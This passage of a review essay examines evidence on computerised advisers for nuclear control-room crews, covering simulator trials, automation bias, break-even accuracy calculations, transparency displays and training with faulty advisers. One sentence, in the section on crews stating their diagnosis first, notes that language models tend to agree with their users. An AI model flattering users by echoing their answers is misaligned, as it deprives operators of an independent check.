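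*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in which three crews of three used the system in a full-scope simulator of their own control room. In August 2016, two crews dealt with a failure that cut off letdown, the water that the plant continuously draws from the core loop for cleaning. Each crew did this with the plant's existing control board, with a digital replacement, and with a digital board that included COSS. In August 2017, with PRO-AID running live, a third crew faced two more faults in the same plant system.

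The first was a small leak in the letdown line. PRO-AID detected a problem within 18 seconds, while readings took 26 minutes to reach the plant's alarm limits. PRO-AID could narrow the location only to a stretch of piping and could not tell a leak from a blockage. COSS recommended isolating the line and keeping the plant running. Then a seal on a coolant pump leaked too slowly to set off any alarm, and the crew used the highlighted seal and the pressure readings to diagnose the leak within two minutes.

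The 18 seconds measures only the program's speed. Ulrich and colleagues report no run of the same leak without COSS, so the trial does not show how soon operators would have noticed the reduced flow themselves. Both faults were minor, and the crew was not managing an accident at the same time.

The researchers used what operators said during and after the runs as evidence. Operators liked the early warning and wanted to see how PRO-AID had reached its conclusion. They also raised problems that timing their responses would not have revealed. For instance, COSS highlighted the leaking pipework, but the operators thought the reduced flow was the reading to look at. They worried that an operator following an on-screen procedure at the control boards would concentrate on it and miss other information.

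They worried most that a wrong diagnosis from COSS could cause tunnel vision, drawing everyone's attention away from the real fault. Ulrich and colleagues answer that operators can dismiss the warning, and that the diagram shows the suspect part among its neighbours. But a crew with tunnel vision may not look at the neighbouring readings. The researchers describe no run in which the diagnosis was wrong, so the trial did not test these safeguards.

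The 2017 crew also tried a simpler version for the turbine controls, which identified the faulty part and left the response to the operators. It could replace a reading identified as faulty with an estimate, and it displayed a message about the change. If it misidentified a working sensor as faulty, it would replace a correct reading with a wrong one.

### How a screen can present advice

The screen that Cho and Lee designed for abnormal events before a reactor shuts down matches several of the Idaho operators' requests. Those operators wanted trend graphs, few details until they asked for them, and a way to check the diagnosis.

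When the adviser detects an abnormal event, a button lights up on the plant's ordinary display, and pressing it opens the diagnosis screen. This screen shows the likely condition, its procedure number and the time left before a trip. A table lists the procedure's entry conditions and shows whether the plant meets each one. A warning appears if a sensor seems faulty. Selecting any item shows its current readings, limits and trends in a shared panel.

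When an operator selects another diagnosis from the ranked list, the rest of the screen changes to match. An operator who doubts a diagnosis of a leaking steam generator tube could switch to a leaking relief valve and see whether its entry conditions fit better.

The entry conditions are probably the most valuable part of the design, because they come from the plant's engineers, not the network. If the network diagnoses a tube leak with 90% confidence but the radiation condition is not met, the crew has a specific reason to hesitate. The coloured diagram of contributing systems is a weaker check, since it comes from the same network as the diagnosis.

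The layout also makes some of these checks easy to skip. The other candidates stay hidden until the operator asks for them, so a hurried crew may see only one. A button beside the diagnosis leads to the procedure and bypasses the table of entry conditions. A trial could show whether crews would take this shortcut. Cho and Lee's paper presents a design but no test of whether it helps crews. They plan to connect the screen to a simulator and measure operators' situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

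### EGIS: large gains among students

Korean researchers have measured the effects of the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS), the procedure system that hides unnecessary steps. EGIS uses written rules to select tasks and a model of mass and energy flows through the plant to trace the effects of a fault. A recurrent neural network, similar to the LSTM but simpler, then diagnoses the accident. The network is designed to cope with faulty sensors.

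*Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024) describes a trial in which 17 nuclear engineering students carried out the first checks and the diagnosis after a reactor shutdown, using the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a simplified training simulator. The eight students with EGIS took 2 minutes 47 seconds on average, compared with 15 minutes 21 seconds for the nine with paper procedures. The EGIS group rated their workload at 1.9 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.8 for the paper group.

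A time difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but much of it may come from operators having less to do. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that EGIS had removed 95% of the tasks in earlier scenario tests. The comparison with paper procedures also overstates the system's benefit, because Korea's newer reactors already have computerised ones.

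The evidence on errors is much weaker. Two students using paper procedures made a wrong diagnosis, and none using EGIS did. If EGIS had no effect, both wrong diagnoses would still have fallen in the paper group about one time in four. Students missed five tasks with paper procedures and one with EGIS, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in EGIS's favour about one time in seven. Kang and Lee do not identify the accidents they used or describe any case in which EGIS was wrong.

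A year later, *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System* (Kang, Koo and Lee, 2025) compared paper procedures with two versions of EGIS. One showed only the list of tasks, while the full version also had the displays of the plant's systems and safety functions. Seven graduate students completed 21 runs.

| Average result | Paper | EGIS, tasks only | Full EGIS |
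|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the tasks | 24 min 8 s | 13 min 16 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Workload rating (lower is easier) | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 12.9 | 23.3 | 27.7 |
| Score on questions about plant readings | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Nearly all the time saved came from the shorter list of tasks. The extra displays took off only another 46 seconds.

The self-rating of situation awareness adds up how well people think they understand the situation and how much attention they have available, then subtracts how demanding it feels. Any aid that makes a task feel easier will therefore raise the score, even if people know no more about the plant. The other measure tests knowledge directly, with questions about whether particular readings are steady or drifting. A score of 0.5 would be guesswork and 1 would be perfect. Only full EGIS led to significantly better scores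 than paper on this test.

That result is encouraging, because Qing and colleagues had found lower awareness with ordinary computer-based procedures. A good overview of the plant may make up for what people miss while following a screen. But Kang and colleagues do not report the order of the runs, which matters when the same people repeat a task. They describe students' performance before and after the introduction of EGIS, which suggests that the students used the paper procedures first. If so, practice explains some of the improvement. It could also explain why the students' results became more alike, which the researchers credit to EGIS.

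An earlier aid for choosing among abnormal operating procedures produced smaller gains. Abbas and colleagues report that Hsieh and colleagues tried it with 32 graduate students in 2012. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%.

### A recommendation system in a chemical plant

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, which is the nearest evidence from another industry. In it, 48 volunteers, mostly students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. All of them had procedures on a screen, and 25 also received recommendations from a computer.

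The adviser used an influence diagram, a network that links possible faults, readings and actions by their probabilities and gives each outcome a value. In the first scenario, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into a tank failed and the pressure began to fall. The diagram detected that the flow was too low even though the control was on automatic, attributed this to a failed control valve, and recommended setting the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, based on reinforcement learning, then suggested an exact value of 5.6. The adviser would have ignored any value outside the recommended range. This limits the learned program, which an engineer cannot inspect the way they can the diagram.

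In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply failed and the operator had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, a temperature control failed and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the plant fixed the control.

People who received recommendations acted faster in the two nitrogen scenarios, but there was no significant difference in the third and most complex scenario. People with the adviser were less frustrated, although overall workload did not differ significantly. Their average heart rate was also lower, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance and came from only 31 people. The researchers conclude that the adviser noticeably reduced workload, but these results do not support so strong a conclusion.

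The most useful finding is that the group with recommendations scored significantly lower on situation awareness, yet the two groups' ratings of their own awareness did not differ significantly. The experimenters tested awareness during each run by asking what the plant was doing and what would happen next, and participants rated themselves afterwards. An operator can apparently know less about the plant without feeling less aware, so a trial that relies on self-ratings may miss the loss. Abbas and colleagues, who analyse 47 participants from the same experiment, describe awareness as improved in their summary but warn in their introduction that the adviser may reduce it.

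The advice was also briefly wrong. When the main nitrogen supply failed, the adviser first attributed the problem to the control valve, then changed its diagnosis about ten seconds later when the problem persisted. In the temperature scenario, its first recommendation did not work, so it then advised calling the supervisor. In both cases, the adviser used the plant's response to correct itself. But Mietkiewicz and colleagues did not separately measure how people responded to the initial wrong advice, or test advice that stayed wrong.

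### Halden and the lumberjack dispute

A meta-analysis of 18 studies, most of them done outside real workplaces, found that when a system takes over more of the work, people perform better and have less to do as long as it functions. When it fails, they do worse than people with less automation, partly because they have lost track of the situation. Psychologists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect.

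Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that it applied to trained crews doing realistic work. They re-examined a 2002 Halden experiment with eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation in a computerised procedure system. In some runs, a valve failed to close.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload did not fall, and crews handled the failures about equally well at every degree of automation.

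Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who had proposed the effect, were not persuaded. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, they point out that the procedure system kept working when the valve failed. The crews therefore had a sound aid throughout, which might well help them deal with a broken valve. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance, and eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of how well they kept track of the work did follow the lumberjack pattern.

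Wickens and colleagues are right on the main point, that an experiment cannot show what wrong advice does if its crews never receive any. But the experiment did test an adviser that works, and with licensed crews it did not find the lighter workload that EGIS produced among students. Experienced operators may already have less trouble with paper procedures, so an aid saves them less effort.

*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) discusses three other experiments. At a French simulator, people did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, but the automation had no effect on their workload, awareness or response to failures. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. In 2009, researchers at Halden automated the start-up of a whole plant to half power and searched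 the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of what was happening. They identified 17 probable cases, but after specialists reviewed these, the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate how automated each of the six scenarios in the third experiment, from 1998, was. Different reasonable formulas put the scenarios in almost any order. A rule such as "more automation, less awareness" is hard to apply to a control room if people can't agree on which of two designs is more automated.

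*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compared a computer that acted only if the operator approved with one that continued unless the operator intervened. Novice operators (students) felt more time pressure with the second, more automated computer, but their overall workload did not differ significantly between the two.

### Calculated benefits

Researchers can also estimate an adviser's benefit from tables of human error, without running a trial. In *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, Lee, Kim and Seong (2007) considered a steam generator tube rupture in which all the pressuriser pressure sensors had failed. The reactor would not shut down automatically, so an operator had to recognise the problem and trip the reactor by hand. The adviser combined digital indicators, fault diagnosis, computerised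 procedures and a check on the operator's actions.

They took the operator's error rates from Swain and Guttmann's handbook and entered them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that updates the likelihood of each accident as readings come in. For a skilled operator, the results depended heavily on how reliable the adviser was:

| Adviser's reliability | Chance of failing to trip the reactor | Change |
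|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 1.74% | |
| 99.9% | 0.50% | 71% lower |
| 99% | 0.95% | 46% lower |
| 95% | 1.95% | 12% higher |

With the fault diagnosis alone, at 95% reliability, the chance of failure was 2.9%. The reason lies in the formula for assessing the situation:

chance of a correct assessment = operator right × (adviser right + adviser wrong × q) + operator wrong × adviser right × r

Here q is the chance that an operator keeps a right answer when the adviser is wrong, and r is the chance that an operator gives up a wrong answer when the adviser is right. Lee and colleagues assumed that both were 0.5 for skilled operators.

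Suppose an operator is right 98% of the time, the adviser is right 95% of the time, and q and r are both 0.5. With the adviser, the operator is right 0.98 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) + 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 96.5%, of the time, which is worse than the operator alone. At these values of q and r, an adviser helps only if it is right more often than the operator. Most of the predictors that reach 95% on simulated accidents would not help if operators were as good as the handbook assumes.

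But the formula's accuracy depends on q and r, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. They set both at 0.3 for novices. A novice would then give in to wrong advice 70% of the time and accept right advice only 30% of the time, which is hard to believe. The formula also treats the operator's and the adviser's mistakes as independent, although in this accident both might be relying on the same failed sensors. The researchers call the model a feasibility study and ask for experiments.

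Such small numbers would be hard to confirm by experiment. A trial would need roughly 1,100 runs with the adviser and another 1,100 without it to reliably detect a fall from 1.74% to 0.50%. The EGIS trial had 17 people. Two of the nine who used paper procedures misdiagnosed the accident, about ten times the rate at which novices without an adviser fail in the calculation. But with so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

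Trials would be better used to measure q and r. Researchers could choose accidents that crews often misjudge and make the adviser wrong in a known share of runs. With a few dozen crews, they could then roughly estimate how often people change their minds in each direction and use those estimates in the formula.

### How good the trials are

| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Was the advice wrong? |
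|---|---|---|---|
| COSS (Ulrich and colleagues) | 9 licensed operators | Existing and digital boards, for one fault | No case described |
| EGIS, 2024 (Kang and Lee) | 17 students | Paper procedures | No case described |
| EGIS, 2025 (Kang and colleagues) | 7 graduate students | Paper procedures | No case described |
| Chemical plant (Mietkiewicz and colleagues) | 48 volunteers, mostly students | On-screen procedures | Briefly, in two scenarios |
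| Halden procedures (Jamieson and Skraaning) | 8 licensed crews | Work by hand | No, only the plant failed |

Students are a reasonable choice for testing whether a screen is confusing, but they are a poor guide to how much an adviser would help a crew, because they have more to gain from being shown the next step and less knowledge with which to question it. The students also worked without the supervisor and colleagues who, in a real control room, might catch an error or persuade each other to make one. Park, Kim and colleagues, in *An Experimental Analysis on the CNS Simulator Comparing Human Performance*, set out to measure how students and operators differ on the simulator used for EGIS. Such a comparison could show which results carry over to licensed crews.

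In most of these trials, the people who built the adviser also tested it, and they chose events that it could handle. For the turbine version of COSS, the developers picked faults whose signs a program could feasibly detect. The chemical-plant team built its influence diagram around components that mattered in the test scenarios. These choices are sensible for developing a prototype, but they leave out the unfamiliar accidents in which crews most need help.

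The same problem can enter a carefully planned experiment. In *A Pilot Study Investigating the Effects of Advanced Nuclear Power Plant Control*, LeBlanc, Powers and colleagues (2015) prepared a test in Idaho of new overview displays. Each crew was to face easy and hard accidents, with and without the displays, in an order that varied between crews. Specialists listed in advance the actions a crew should take, so that observers could score them. This design would have dealt with practice effects and measured what crews did. But the person who designed the displays also helped write the scenarios, and one aim of the scenarios was to make ample use of the displays. The pilot had only two participants, both former Navy operators, and the trainer filled the third position.

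Researchers often measure workload because they can use a questionnaire with any task and only a handful of people. Workload matters to operators, but a crew can feel relaxed while following the wrong procedure. Measuring time has a similar weakness, because finishing the first checks twelve minutes sooner protects the core only if the crew then acts correctly. The chemical-plant researchers came closest to measuring an outcome, by scoring how quickly the tank's pressure recovered. For reactors, the best example is still the Kuosheng trial published in 1990, in which testers recorded how long the top of the fuel stayed above the water.

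## What operators do when the advice is wrong

Lee and colleagues had to assume how often operators keep a correct answer when the adviser is wrong. The simulator trials could not provide this figure because their advisers were almost never wrong. Psychologists have measured it, mostly with students running simulated systems other than reactors.

### Two errors and their causes

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition of automation bias, which is using a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads people to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call a commission error, or to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, an omission error.

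A crew would make a commission error if the broken tube was in steam generator A but the crew closed off B because the screen named B. It would make an omission error if the screen reported a large leak in one generator but missed a small one in another, and the crew stopped looking. The omission may be harder to catch, because the screen shows nothing for the crew to check. In medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the tendency to stop searching is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal.

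One reason people follow wrong advice is that accepting a diagnosis takes much less work than making one. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* links automation bias to people's general preference for the easier route. People also monitor a machine poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments. This happened to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not fix it.

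The other proposed cause is trust built up by a long run of correct advice. Each right answer makes the next check seem less worthwhile, and skipping a check does no harm until the adviser is wrong. Skipping checks is partly sensible. If an adviser has been right 200 times and a full check would take five of the crew's last ten minutes, the crew has a reason to skip it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

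In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) directly compared two kinds of failure in a computer aid. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had an aid that was right every time for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. A control group had no aid.

When the aid was right, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with less workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both cancelled some of that benefit, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid had disappeared took longer and made somewhat more errors, which suggests that they had to start thinking about the problem again. An adviser that shows "unknown" for an unfamiliar accident should therefore do less harm than one that guesses, even though it leaves the crew without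 help when they need it.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured how many people follow a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair, while doing two side tasks. They could open the readings they needed with a click. One group of 14 had no aid. The other three groups each had a different aid. The first gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions itself once the student agreed.

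The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no significant difference.

If 93% of the aided students would also have been right without the aid, these figures imply that roughly six in ten of those students kept the right answer against its advice. Lee and colleagues assumed five in ten for skilled operators.

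Of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

A second experiment, with 88 students, examined this more closely by stopping the simulation and asking what they had just seen. Eleven students followed a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Five of them had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". It is a problem for designs like Cho and Lee's, which rely on the crew to compare the diagnosis with a table of entry conditions. A record that the crew opened the table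 would not show that anyone had taken in its contents.

The second experiment also tested the effect of a long run of correct advice. Students trusted the aid more as it kept being right, but they did not make more errors. Among those who had never seen it fail, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. The difference could easily be due to chance, and twenty diagnoses over a few hours are a poor test of how years of reliable service would affect operators.

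Error rates varied widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of similar tasks, in which 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed a wrong diagnosis. No single figure from this work can safely be applied to reactor crews.

Pilots make the same errors as students. In a 2001 experiment, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that identified whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. Pilots responded better with the aid than without it when its information was correct, but worse when it was wrong, mostly because they followed the aid even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do.

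Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, reports a similar pattern for a simulated robot arm. People did better with an autopilot than with an on-screen guidance line while both were correct, but worse when wrong coordinates steered the arm towards a table.

### False indicators in a reactor control room

The evidence from nuclear operators is much more limited. In the 1980s, Blackman and Nelson observed during an evaluation that operators tended to believe a computerised procedure even when it was wrong, but they did not measure how often this happened. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) tested what operators do when the control-room displays are false, to find out whether a cyberattack could mislead a crew by making a damaged plant look normal.

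Two operators worked as one crew for three days in a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. They faced leaks into the residual heat removal system, like the one Roth and colleagues had used, and leaks through a stuck relief valve, as at Three Mile Island. The crew handled each kind once with correct indicators and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal values. Other faults mixed in made the leaks harder to anticipate.

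The core had enough cooling in every run. False indicators did not significantly affect the operators' ratings of their workload or performance. The operators noticed that some readings did not fit their own actions, joked that one run "could be a cyber-attack", and said that another reminded them of Three Mile Island. They told the researchers that their job was to follow the procedures and stabilise the plant, and that diagnosis normally came later. On the first day they had tried to work out what was wrong, but afterwards they mostly followed the steps.

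This supports the case for symptom-based procedures, since the crew kept the core cool without knowing the cause. The evidence is weak, though, because one crew cannot represent operators in general, automatic safety systems did part of the work, and the crew always worked with the true indicators first, while it was still learning to use the simulator. The crew also had no adviser. A wrong diagnosis could affect people differently from false instruments, because an operator can compare one gauge with another, while a diagnosis offers an explanation for all of them.

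The result also seems to conflict with the hard tube rupture scenario at Halden, where no crew with a false valve indicator ordered the backup valve closed in time. But the Halden study measured whether crews met a time limit, while this study measured whether the core stayed cool.

### How accurate an adviser has to be

Lee and colleagues' calculation showed that an adviser can be right most of the time and still make a crew worse. A simpler formula gives the accuracy it needs. Let e0 be the crew's error rate without advice, er its error rate when the advice is right, and ew its error rate when the advice is wrong. If the adviser is right in a share a of accidents, the crew's overall error rate is:

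error rate with advice = a × er + (1 − a) × ew

Advice helps only if this is lower than e0. Rearranging gives the break-even accuracy:

a > (ew − e0) ÷ (ew − er)

Suppose, for illustration, that a crew errs in 10% of accidents without an adviser, 3% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Right advice then lowers the chance of error by 7 percentage points and wrong advice raises it by 30, so it takes more than four right answers to make up for one wrong one. To reduce the crew's errors overall, the adviser must be right more than 81% of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.37).

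| Adviser is right | Crew errs, if wrong advice misleads it 40% of the time | Crew errs, if wrong advice misleads it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 81% | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| 70% | 14.1% | 23.1% |

The results for students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment were close to the illustration. The students misdiagnosed about 9% of faults without an aid, almost none with correct advice, and 43% with wrong advice. At these rates, an aid would have to be right about 79% of the time for them to do as well with it as without it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a common rule that aids that are right less than 70 to 75% of the time may leave people worse off than having no aid.

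A crew that makes fewer errors than the one in the illustration needs a more accurate adviser. If the crew erred only 5% of the time alone, correct advice would lower its error rate by only 2 percentage points, and the adviser's break-even accuracy would rise to 95%.

### Accuracy in the accident that matters

Many machine-learning predictors score above 95% on simulated accidents, which would exceed most of these thresholds. But the accuracy in the formula is the adviser's accuracy in the accidents a crew will actually face. If the adviser were as inaccurate as the network that identified only 7 of 30 accidents on a second simulator, the crew in the example would err about 31% of the time instead of 10%.

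An average can hide this. Suppose nine accidents in ten are familiar, and the adviser is right in 99% of those but only half of the unfamiliar ones. If the crew's error rates after right and wrong advice stay the same, its overall error rate falls from 10% to about 5%, but its rate in unfamiliar accidents rises to 21.5%. An owner who looked only at the average would conclude that the adviser had halved the crew's errors, although it had more than doubled them in the accidents that designers and procedure writers are least likely to have foreseen. DISKET raised the same concern because it narrowed the operators' search.

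*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns of the same danger in hospitals, where a busy doctor may not question a confident mistake by a system that is usually reliable.

Wrong advice is even more harmful when the adviser and the crew fail for the same reason. Suppose a steam-line radiation monitor fails and reads normal after a tube rupture. The adviser diagnoses a pipe break, and an operator who checks the same monitor sees a reading that appears to confirm the diagnosis. The check adds no information but makes the crew more confident. If shared failures like this one cause wrong advice to mislead the crew 70% of the time, the break-even accuracy rises from 81% to 90%.

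Accidents that are hard for crews to diagnose may also be hard for the adviser. Its advice would then be right mostly when the crew did not need it. Testing the adviser with failed sensors and showing the crew which instruments a diagnosis depends on would partly address this problem. The most useful check is a measurement the adviser did not use, such as a laboratory sample from the steam generator.

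### Showing how the machine reached its answer

Designers most often propose making the adviser easier to understand. Psychologists call a display "transparent" if it shows what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. One example is a display of feature scores, which show how much each input contributed to a neural network's diagnosis.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 studies. Transparency generally improved performance and situation awareness, usually without adding workload, though some studies found no effect. Twelve studies used participants who were not experts in the task, and only one was in the nuclear field.

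That study, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In the first two, displays showed what automatic controllers and protection systems were doing to particular pieces of equipment. With these displays, crews responded to faults faster and found the work less complex. In the third, a program started up the whole plant from cold while the crew watched, and extra displays showed which step the program was on, what it had done and what it would do next. These displays had no clear benefit, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that crews using them detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

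Crews may have watched the program's displays instead of the plant's, as supervisors using EOPTS had done. The program in this experiment acted on the plant, so the result does not apply directly to one that only gives advice. But the result suggests that explaining a single controller is easier than explaining a program that works through a long procedure.

Later experiments measured the effect separately for right and wrong advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A computer recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the screen also showed how the computer had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. Students could spot a mistake by comparing this information with the map.

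With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice 91% of the time, up from 86%, and rejected wrong advice 73% of the time, compared with 72%. They were also faster, trusted the computer more and were more inclined to agree with it. They made fewer errors overall, almost entirely because they accepted correct advice more often.

In practice runs without the computer, the students chose wrongly about 17% of the time. With this rate and the figures above, the break-even formula gives an accuracy of about 79% for the simpler display, so a computer that was right 75% of the time brought no gain. For the fuller display, it gives about 56%. The students had less experience during the practice runs, so both thresholds are probably too low. Transparency was still useful here, but it did not protect the students against wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara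 and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

Letting people choose when to see the explanation did not help either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, gave students this choice in a similar task. The students asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but their decisions were no more accurate. In earlier studies that the paper describes, transparency did not make up for high time pressure or competing tasks, both of which a crew faces in an accident.

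Showing the underlying data can work better. Wickens describes experiments with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. A computer recommended how to keep two aircraft apart, and after a run of correct advice it recommended a move that would bring one of them too close to a third. Half the participants also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes, which the ordinary radar screen showed poorly. This display greatly reduced the harm from the wrong advice and helped a little when the advice was right.

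The altitude display gave controllers information that was independent of the computer's reasoning and hard to get elsewhere. The students choosing vehicles already had the relevant data on the map. This is a reason for a reactor adviser to show operators the plant readings that bear on its diagnosis, including those that contradict it, rather than a chart of what influenced the network.

### Confidence levels and reminders

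Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its confidence is lower. In a flight-simulation study by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice about icing. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the computer labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident for about half the students. Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time and somewhat confident advice 60%. Students used the labels, rejecting 74% of wrong advice labelled somewhat confident and 64% of wrong advice labelled highly confident. But they also rejected more of the right advice when it was labelled somewhat confident, and overall they did no better than students without labels. Confidence estimates also did not help students steer a simulated ship away from collisions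 in Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), *Transparent systems, opaque results*.

A reactor crew would have less reliable confidence labels than the participants in the vehicle experiment, because a classifier can report very high confidence during an accident that was not in its training data. The experiment suggests that people are least likely to catch an error when the computer reports high confidence, so a confidence display could do harm unless the adviser can also detect unfamiliar events.

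Reminders to be careful have done little. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever people's trust in the computer was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display, but it did not make them more accurate. The warning Manzey and colleagues gave before their first experiment had not been enough either.

### Diagnosing first, and practising with a faulty adviser

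A crew could instead commit to its own diagnosis before it sees the adviser's. The supervisor would state what has failed and why, then open the adviser's screen. Wickens points out that people remember and understand a situation better when they have actively worked on it. None of the experiments above tested this order, so the argument for it is based on reasoning.

Suppose the crew is right 90% of the time, the adviser is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would agree on a wrong answer in at most 0.5% of accidents. In about 14%, only one of them would be right, and their disagreement would give the crew a reason to recheck its answer. The adviser would be right in about two-thirds of those cases, so a crew that always kept its first answer would lose most of the benefit of having an adviser.

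Having the crew state its own diagnosis has drawbacks. It takes time, and a crew that has committed itself aloud may defend its answer. Agreement between the crew and the adviser would also be less reassuring if both relied on the same faulty sensors. The adviser must not receive the crew's answer, which matters most for language models because they tend to agree with their users.

The evidence for practice with failures is stronger. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The first group's trust slowly recovered as the aid kept being right, but they continued to check 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others.

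Reactor crews already train in simulators, so an instructor could make the adviser fail at little extra cost. It would be sensible to include several kinds of failure, such as a wrong diagnosis, a missed second fault and a failed sensor. The students met both wrong diagnoses within hours, but in a plant the next failure may be years away, and nobody knows how long the effect would last. I still expect this to be the most cost-effective of the remedies here.

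### Ignoring good advice, and losing the skill to do without it

People can also trust an adviser too little, which psychologists call disuse. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier ship experiment in which people followed an aid only 71% of the time, though it was right 87% of the time. Ships passed more than twice as far apart when people followed it. People accepted 89% of recommendations to turn right, which matched the standard rule for avoiding collisions, but only 63% of those to turn left, which broke it. A reactor crew might likewise reject advice that departs from its training, as Dunn's warning about the injection pumps would have done, in an accident that the training does not fit.

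Errors make operators even more likely to ignore an adviser. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, it took about twenty correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after a single wrong one. An adviser for rare accidents has few chances to regain trust. If it has also produced years of false alarms, as the earlier calculation suggests it could, the crew will have good reason to ignore the next alarm. Too much practice with the adviser's failures could also lead crews to ignore it.

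In the newer ship experiment, people followed the aid less on harder problems, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. The aid's mistakes on those problems had lowered their trust. Disuse and automation bias can therefore occur with the same adviser, and a designer who reduces one may increase the other.

A reliable adviser may also erode the skills a crew needs when the adviser fails. Manzey and colleagues took the aid away at the end of their first experiment. Students who had used it still diagnosed faults faster than at the start, but those whose aid had also carried out the response became slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within limits, while the other aided groups improved. This suggests that leaving the actions to the crew, as advisers do, protects those skills.

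The experiment lasted two days, and Manzey and colleagues warn that it may understate what happens over months or years. Operators seldom diagnose a real accident, so they keep that skill mainly through simulator training. If every session included a working adviser, they would get no practice diagnosing accidents on their own. Plants could avoid this by switching the adviser off in some sessions.

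### Does stress make people rely on advice more?

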